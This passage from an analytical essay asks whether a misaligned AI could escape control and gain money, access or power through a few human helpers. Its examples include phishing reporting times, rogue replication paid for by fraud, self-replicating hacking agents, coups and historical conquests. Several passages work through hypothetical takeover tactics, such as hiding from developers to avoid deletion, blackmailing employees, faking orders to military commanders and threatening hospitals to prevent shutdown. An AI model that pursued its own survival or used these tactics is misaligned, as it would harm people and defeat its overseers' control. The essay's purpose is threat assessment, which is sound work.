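An AI could also email everyone at once, and then the defenders' speed would matter more than the order of replies. Lain and colleagues found that about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if 100 employees received the same email, between eight and 25 would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. That seems optimistic for eight reports. If each has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, the chance that at least one does is only 57%, compared with 93% for 25 reports. The company in the study sent its emails at random times, so the study did not measure how employees would respond to a mass mailing.

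An attacker who emails a large workforce will often get a password before defenders receive a report. DomainTools' *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) gives Verizon's median time for falling for a phishing email as 49 seconds. Verizon probably measures from when someone opens the email, not when it arrives, so the figure is only roughly comparable with reporting times.

A stolen password is usually only the first step, so defenders may still have time to prevent harm. The Binance hackers needed days to reach the wallets, which would have been long enough to act on a warning. At Bybit, a report made after the transfer could not have saved anything. An AI that works faster than human intruders will leave defenders less time between the first stolen password and the harm.

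Somebody also has to act on the report. Twitter's employees reported some of the fraudulent calls in 2020, and the attack continued. If a is the fraction of reports that get a prompt response, the formula becomes p / (p + ar). With 2% complying, 10% reporting and one report in ten getting a prompt response, the attacker's chance of winning over one person rises from one in six to two in three, and the chance of winning over three rises from one in 216 to about 30%. The company could then gain as much by responding promptly to every report as by getting ten times as many people to report.

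Victims could raise the alarm, but few do so quickly. In the ETH Zurich study, only 6% of those who fell for a phishing email and saw no training page reported it immediately. Most of the others probably hadn't realised they had been fooled, though some may have been embarrassed. Shame must matter more in romance fraud, and anyone who reported taking a bribe would be confessing to a crime.

Blackmail victims have a similar reason to keep quiet. A company that supplies data to Verizon found that about one in 500 employees had viewed compromising material, such as extremist content, on a work computer. An AI that identified those employees could approach them with much less risk of being reported.

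Some deceptions leave the victim with nothing to report. In one that Verizon describes, attackers sign an employee up for a flood of spam, then pose as the help desk on Microsoft Teams and offer to fix it. She lets them control her computer. If the spam then stops, she may be grateful. Security software may not detect the attack either, because the attackers use remote-access tools that her employer has approved.

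### How long a group can keep a secret

A plan that takes years faces another danger, which is that somebody who knows about it will talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes modelled this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), mainly to test whether events such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. Suppose N people know a secret and each has a small chance s of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate of exposure, so the chance that the secret comes out within t years is

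1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − s)^N))

He estimated s from three secrets that came out: the internet surveillance by America's National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure. A moon hoax involving 411,000 people would probably have come out within four years.

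This seems to strongly favor a small plot. Fifty informed helpers would have only a 0.02% chance of exposing it in a year, compared with 64% in the invented plan with ten tasks.

But Grimes's estimate of how often people leak is a poor guide to a small plot. He counted about 30,000 people at the NSA, most of whom presumably knew little about the programme, so the estimate understates how likely those who did know were to leak. The FBI case involved about 500 people and implies a leak rate per person dozens of times higher.

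Critics object that the model's leak rate is estimated only from plots that somebody exposed. If many others are still secret, people leak even less often than Grimes estimated. However, his three secrets had all lasted for years, and including plots that collapsed within weeks would raise his estimate. The formula also gives strange results for very large groups. The yearly rate for a whole group can't exceed one, so a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting a year.

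People can also discover a plot without a leak. The London warehouse fire led the police to look for the men who set it. Renting servers and hiring couriers would give the police much less reason to investigate, so an AI might stay hidden for longer by avoiding visible harm until it no longer needed to hide.

### The warnings of late 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Criminals and other attackers are combining hacking tools built to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resulting agents search exhaustively, learn from failure at once and cost little to run. But they exploit only familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks good security practice can prevent nearly all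 the attacks it has seen.

These agents are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that this may change if future tools are designed for stealth. A misaligned AI would have more reason than most criminals to avoid detection, because discovery could lead its developer to delete it. The AI agent that pressured an open-source maintainer was not discreet, but it tried to hide evidence of what it had done.

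The attacks came after plenty of warning. In June, an alliance of intelligence agencies from five countries, including Britain, said AI would transform hacking within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November the head of the National Cyber Security Centre blamed weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long".

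### Whether anyone fixes the problem

Organisations often leave known weaknesses unfixed. The American government keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws they had, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had about two years' notice of 80% of the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day.

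The typical organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11 the year before, so the delay isn't simply laziness. Verizon suspects that there is a limit to how quickly organisations can fix them, and even in the best years 60% to 70% were still open after a week. That limit is worrying because AI can find weaknesses faster and so give defenders still more to fix.

Warnings sometimes work. In 2024 criminals broke into the accounts of about 165 organisations that stored data with Snowflake. Verizon later found that 14% of organisations had an administrator's account on Snowflake without a second login check, compared with 37% on general cloud services. It concluded that most customers had learned from the attacks. That is plausible, but we would need a figure from before the attacks to know how much customers changed.

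Turning on a login check is also easier than getting help desk staff to suspect every caller. Similar deceptions reportedly still worked in 2025, two years after the attack on MGM, even though newspapers had described the trick. Companies seem to learn fastest when the fix is easy and the victim is similar to them, and they seem to treat many other attacks as routine crime.

If thousands of criminals are already using AI agents, a misaligned AI could benefit, because one more strange phone call won't make anybody suspect an AI with plans of its own. But those criminals also give defenders practice, and a help desk that has learned to ring callers back will do so whoever is calling. On present evidence, I think failed attempts often give a well-run organisation enough warning to protect itself, but they do much less to stop the attacker from succeeding elsewhere.

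### Measuring the race

To settle whether failed attempts warn defenders in time, investigators would need to record when each attacker first approached somebody, when somebody first reported it, when defenders acted, and when the attacker first gained something useful. They would have to include failed attacks, which breach statistics leave out. They would also need to know how long other organisations took to block the same attacker.

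A large company could collect some of this evidence fairly cheaply. It could send one fake phishing email to all its staff at once, without telling the security team, and count how many people entered a password before the team blocked the page. Several companies could then repeat the test with the same email a day apart, to find out whether a report at the first company protected the others. AI developers could publish how many outsiders a misbehaving agent had contacted before anyone stopped it. An AI that needs fifty helpers would struggle to recruit them if agents are usually stopped after contacting one or two people, but if agents usually reach hundreds first, defenders can't count on stopping it in time.

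## How much power money and access buy

If an AI found a few helpers before anyone raised the alarm, how much they could help it gain power would depend on the kind of power it sought. Two deceived engineers were enough for the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, but nobody has ever governed a country without the cooperation of many people.

### What stolen money would pay for

An AI trying to survive outside its developer's control would probably spend most of its money on computers. METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) lists the abilities an AI would need to spread by itself, including making money, buying computing power, installing itself on new machines and recognising when a plan isn't working. In 2024 METR named this danger "rogue replication". Whether an AI could fund it through crime depends largely on how the income would compare with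 the cost of the computers.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran a mid-sized model that anybody can download on two Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, renting two for a year costs about $48,000.

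| Sum | Amount | How long it would rent two H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss to romance fraud, FTC | $2,218 | 17 days |
| Average loss to investment fraud, FBI | $118,500 | 2.5 years |
| What Shan Hanes sent from his bank | $47.1 million | 980 years |
| Binance money still missing in late November | Up to $3.4 billion | 71,000 years |
| OpenAI's costs for one quarter | About $23.5 billion | 490,000 years |

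The money lost by one average victim of investment fraud would pay to run a copy of that model for more than two years. But that model is much weaker than the best ones, which probably need more and newer chips. At the late November price in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), renting eight of Nvidia's B300 chips would cost about $760,000 a year, which a successful fraudster could also afford.

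The cost of running an AI may also fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of reports from a research organisation, includes an estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. But much of that saving comes from newer models that match older ones at a lower cost. An AI that moved to a cheaper model would be handing its money to a different AI, which might have different goals.

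According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an AI can support itself if its expected income covers its costs. Any surplus can go towards more copies. Suppose each copy makes $60,000 a year from fraud, pays $48,000 in rent and needs $4,000 to set up another. It could start three more within a year, and those could start their own.

This growth would slow as the copies competed for the same victims and more people reported them. If they somehow took a tenth of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, they would have about $2.1 billion a year, enough for roughly 44,000 pairs of H100s. That would make them a very large criminal organisation, but a small customer by the AI industry's standards.

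OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Its costs for those three months were therefore about $23.5 billion, more than the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime in a year. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about 70 times the value of the cryptocurrency North Korea's hackers are known to have stolen since 2017.

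An escaped AI wouldn't have to pay for its own training, but it couldn't afford to train a successor that kept up with the leading companies' models. The people hunting it could use those companies' newer models. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on leading models. An AI funded by fraud would be heavily outnumbered, unless many of those agents took its side.

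An AI with money still depends on whoever owns the machines it runs on. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that cryptocurrency frees an AI from banks, since nobody can freeze an account or reverse a payment. That is too strong for stablecoins, whose issuers can freeze them, as they did with much of the Binance hackers' money. The claim is closer to true for coins with no issuer. For those, the paper says control remains possible where people exchange coins for ordinary money or goods. A company that rents out servers is one of those places, and it can switch the AI off without having control of its coins.

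The AI might steal computing power instead. Air and colleagues found that several open models could break into a server and install a working copy of themselves. The most successful model did this in a third of the attempts it didn't refuse. The researchers had made the servers easy to break into and left them undefended. Owners of expensive chips also tend to notice when someone else is using them, so stolen machines may be useful mainly as a temporary place for the AI to run.

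### Getting in without help

Deceiving an employee has long been one of the easiest ways into a well-run network, but an AI may soon need to do this much less often.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a test on a simulated company network. Earlier test networks had contained a weakness for the models to find, but this one had no deliberate way in and followed many of the usual security recommendations. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

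*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on a network that AISI had spent five months building. The median cost was $168 and the median time was 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long and cost $429. Verizon found that criminals typically ask about $700 for a login to a network, so an AI could buy a login and pay for the rest of the intrusion for under $900.

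The test lacked some of what makes real intrusions hard. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from hacking. Twelve successes out of 12 are also weak evidence about other networks. Even for this one, they are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%.

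Still, the result weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that limited access and other safeguards would contain an employee's mistake. If an AI can move through a network on its own despite such safeguards, the main protection left is someone noticing it in time.

The ability to hack also changes which people an AI would want. A technician who sells his password becomes less valuable when the AI can get in without it. People would still be useful for physical acts, such as plugging in a machine or collecting a parcel, for owning things, and for giving orders that others accept. Hacking is a poor substitute for these. An AI could alter a land registry to show that its company owned a factory, but the real owner would use the deeds to dispute the claim.

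Almost any adult can collect a parcel or sign a lease, so q, the share of people in a useful position, is close to one for those jobs. People with authority are as scarce as ever. Better hacking therefore makes it more plausible that an AI could gain power through a few people if ordinary helpers are enough, but makes little difference if the AI needs someone with authority, such as a general.

### Breaking things and running them

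The two teenagers who attacked Transport for London disabled more than 140 of its systems, but they couldn't have run the Underground even briefly. A railway needs signals, power, drivers and maintenance at the same time, and losing any one of them can stop the trains.

Suppose a service depends on 20 things, and an intruder has an independent 50% chance of taking control of each. The chance of controlling all 20, which the intruder would need to run the service, is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. Controlling just one may be enough to stop the service, and the intruder would fail to control any only about once in a million attempts. Backups make real services harder to stop than this, but no easier for an intruder to run.

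Destruction also requires much less knowledge, since someone who wipes a hospital's computers doesn't have to know which patient needs which drug.

How long the disruption lasts depends mostly on how quickly the victim can make repairs. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. If repairs take D weeks and the attacker then needs U weeks to break in again, the service is down D / (D + U) of the time. With six weeks for each, it would be down half the time. If the company learned enough from the first attack to keep the attacker out for a year, it would be down about 10% of the time.

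Those figures apply when the victim can get help. A company with a wrecked network usually brings in specialists, who are in limited supply. If an AI attacked a thousand large companies in the same week, most would have to wait, and repairs that normally take six weeks might take six months. No intrusion described so far has tested this. Such an attack is the most worrying possibility in this part of the subject, because it might need no human helpers.

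An AI that has caused disruption could try to gain control by threatening to cause more. Ransom gangs make such threats for money, and some companies pay. Ruling by threats is harder, because people have to believe that refusing will bring an attack and that obeying will prevent one. They also have to keep obeying while they look for a way to remove the threat.

Threats generally work better for stopping people from acting than for making them act, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued about nuclear weapons. An AI that only wanted to be left alone might threaten to attack hospitals if anyone tried to delete it. A government might hesitate for a while, but it would also start disconnecting hospitals from the internet, so the threat would probably weaken every month.

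### Three small armies

Small groups have occasionally taken over whole empires and kept them. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI with only a modest advantage might do something similar.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec emperor hostage. By 1521 he held the capital. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers in 1532, captured the emperor at their first meeting, and ruled through him and later through other puppets. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers at a time.

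Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' weapons were better but not overwhelmingly so, and credits much of their success to strategy and diplomacy. They knew little about the places they invaded and spent a surprising amount of time fighting one another. If their advantages were enough, an AI might not need miraculous technology or unlimited powers of persuasion.

People usually reply that these armies weren't small. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so roughly 99% of his army was local. The allies had their own reasons to fight, including resentment of Aztec rule. Kokotajlo accepts that such alliances were crucial, and suggests that an AI takeover could likewise be a war between groups of humans, one of them advised by AIs that end up in charge.

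That reading is reasonable, and it is a reason not to rely on human solidarity, since the Spanish later broke their treaties and took power over their allies too. But it is very different from the claim that a few people are enough, because an AI in Cortés's position would need tens of thousands of people willing to fight on its side, whatever they thought they were fighting for.

Cortés had already tried ruling through one captive, the emperor, whom he held in the palace. This gave him the empire's obedience only as long as everyone else kept obeying the emperor. The city's people rebelled while the emperor was still captive, and Cortés escaped at night with heavy losses.

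Other readers objected that disease was a major reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the lesson might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Afonso is the best evidence for withdrawing it, because neither plague nor civil war played a part in his success. However, he was the only one of the three who didn't try to govern an empire. He wanted ports, which a garrison can hold without the cooperation of the surrounding country.

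Kokotajlo also denies having picked the successes from a long list of failures, though some expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the larger Spanish force that Cortés defeated in 1520, took an expedition to Florida eight years later. About 300 men marched inland, and four of them reached Mexico. Florida had no emperor to capture and no empire whose subjects wanted a new ally.

The conquests show that control won by a small group can last, since Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries. They are much weaker evidence about how often a small group succeeds, or what it can do without local allies who want to fight.

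### Why a few officers can win

A military coup is the nearest modern equivalent. A few officers sometimes take over a country in a day, apparently without persuading anyone outside their own barracks.

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied coup attempts in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups are contests over what people expect. Most officers don't want to fight their colleagues, and they want to be on the winning side, so they watch for signs of who will win. Plotters often rush to the radio station to convince other officers that the outcome is already settled.

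Suppose an officer gains b by joining a coup that succeeds and loses c by joining one that fails, and thinks it will succeed with probability w. Joining pays if wb is greater than (1 − w)c, which means that

w > c / (b + c)

If failure would hurt an officer nine times as much as success would help him, he has to be more than 90% sure a coup will succeed before he joins it. Opposing a coup that wins is dangerous too, so one piece of news can move a whole army from one side to the other, and the officers' opinions of the plotters may hardly matter.

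In February 1981 about 200 Spanish civil guards stormed parliament and held its members overnight. A general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned commanders and then appeared on television in uniform to oppose the coup. Most of the army stayed where it was, and the guards in parliament surrendered the next day. They had held almost every important politician in the country, but this gave them very little power once other officers expected them to lose.

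This account supports the few-people argument more than it first appears to. If soldiers obey because they expect others to obey, an AI wouldn't have to win them over. It could block the king's broadcast, imitate his voice on the telephone and tell each commander that the others had already joined. The commanders would only have to believe this until enough of them had acted on it to make it true.

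But each commander also has to believe that the others will follow the new ruler. An officer might believe that his colleagues would follow a popular general, but find it very hard to believe that they would follow a computer program. The AI would therefore need a human front man, who might later stop obeying it. Armies can also make orders harder to fake by agreeing in advance on how commanders will check them.

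Thousands of employees at a large company follow instructions from shareholders they have never met, because they expect courts, banks and other employees to recognize the shareholders' authority. An AI that owned a company through a human nominee could benefit from this obedience without talking to any of the staff. It would lose most of the benefit if a court found out and froze the shares. As long as the AI depends on the law, it has to keep its ownership secret, which is possible for a while but gets harder as the company grows.

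### Whether machines could replace the many

If control depends on many people's compliance, an AI could try to stop needing them, as the human plotters in Forethought's report on coups would. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a direct way to do this, in which an escaped AI would hack robots to gain a foothold in the physical world, subdue resistance, and then slowly rebuild the infrastructure it needed under its own control.

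An AI could plausibly be patient enough for this plan, since it could wait far longer than a human dictator, but the plan's beginning is much less plausible at present. Most industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor, and the ones that can walk still need people to make their parts and repair them. Someone who noticed the robots behaving strangely could turn off the electricity.

Replacing most workers with machines doesn't remove the need for the rest. If machines did everything in a power station except one kind of repair, the station would still stop if it needed that repair and the crew refused to do it. An AI that had automated 90% of an economy could therefore remain as dependent on human cooperation as one that had automated half of it.

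Automation would let an AI depend on far fewer people, and a small group is easier to bribe, threaten or deceive. Suppose a country's power grid needs 5,000 engineers. Paying each of them a million dollars to keep working would cost $5 billion, more than the hackers kept from Binance, and 5,000 people could hardly all keep the reason secret. If automation reduced the number to 50, the same bribe would cost $50 million, about what Shan Hanes sent to the people who deceived him.

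The objection that an AI needs the cooperation of many people is strong today, but it will weaken before anyone builds a fully automated economy. Cotra and Lee forecast when an AI would need nobody. It could reach the point of needing only a few thousand people much earlier, and governments could watch for this by counting how many people it takes to keep electricity, water, food and chip production going. They could also insist on keeping more people in those jobs than efficiency requires, though this would be expensive and would work only if those people were able to refuse an order.

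### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

An AI might want something much smaller than control of a country, such as not being switched off. One real case shows how much a few people attached to an AI can help it stay on.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users who had grown very attached to GPT-4o protested loudly, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In February 2026 the company retired it from ChatGPT despite further protests.

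A small minority of ChatGPT's users got a very large company to reverse a decision almost at once, which no experiment on average opinions would have predicted. They acted because they missed GPT-4o, and there is no evidence that it sought any of this.

But OpenAI lost little by giving in. It had the older model ready to run, and the customers were paying. If the company had believed that GPT-4o was dangerous, the same protests would probably have influenced it less, and evidence that the model had organised them would have been a reason to retire it sooner. The users got about six more months with the model, and OpenAI kept the power to decide throughout. That might be enough for an AI that needed only a short delay, perhaps to finish copying itself elsewhere.

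The table sets this case beside the best real examples of each kind of power.

| Kind of power | People needed | Best real example | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Two deceived engineers | Binance theft, 2026 | Up to $3.4 billion still missing after 25 days | Freezes and seizures stopped $2.9 billion; the rest hasn't ended |
| Access | One overworked maintainer | xz Utils, 2022 to 2024 | About 15 months of permission to change the code | A developer investigated a half-second delay |
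| Disruption | Someone at a contractor, reportedly | Marks & Spencer, 2025 | About six weeks without online orders | The company restored its systems |
| Control, tried with a few | About 200 civil guards and some army units | Spain, 1981 | Less than a day | Other officers didn't join |
| Control, with many allies | About 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors | Conquest of Mexico, 1521 | 300 years | Mexican independence |
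| An AI's own survival | A small minority of users | GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026 | About six months | OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT |
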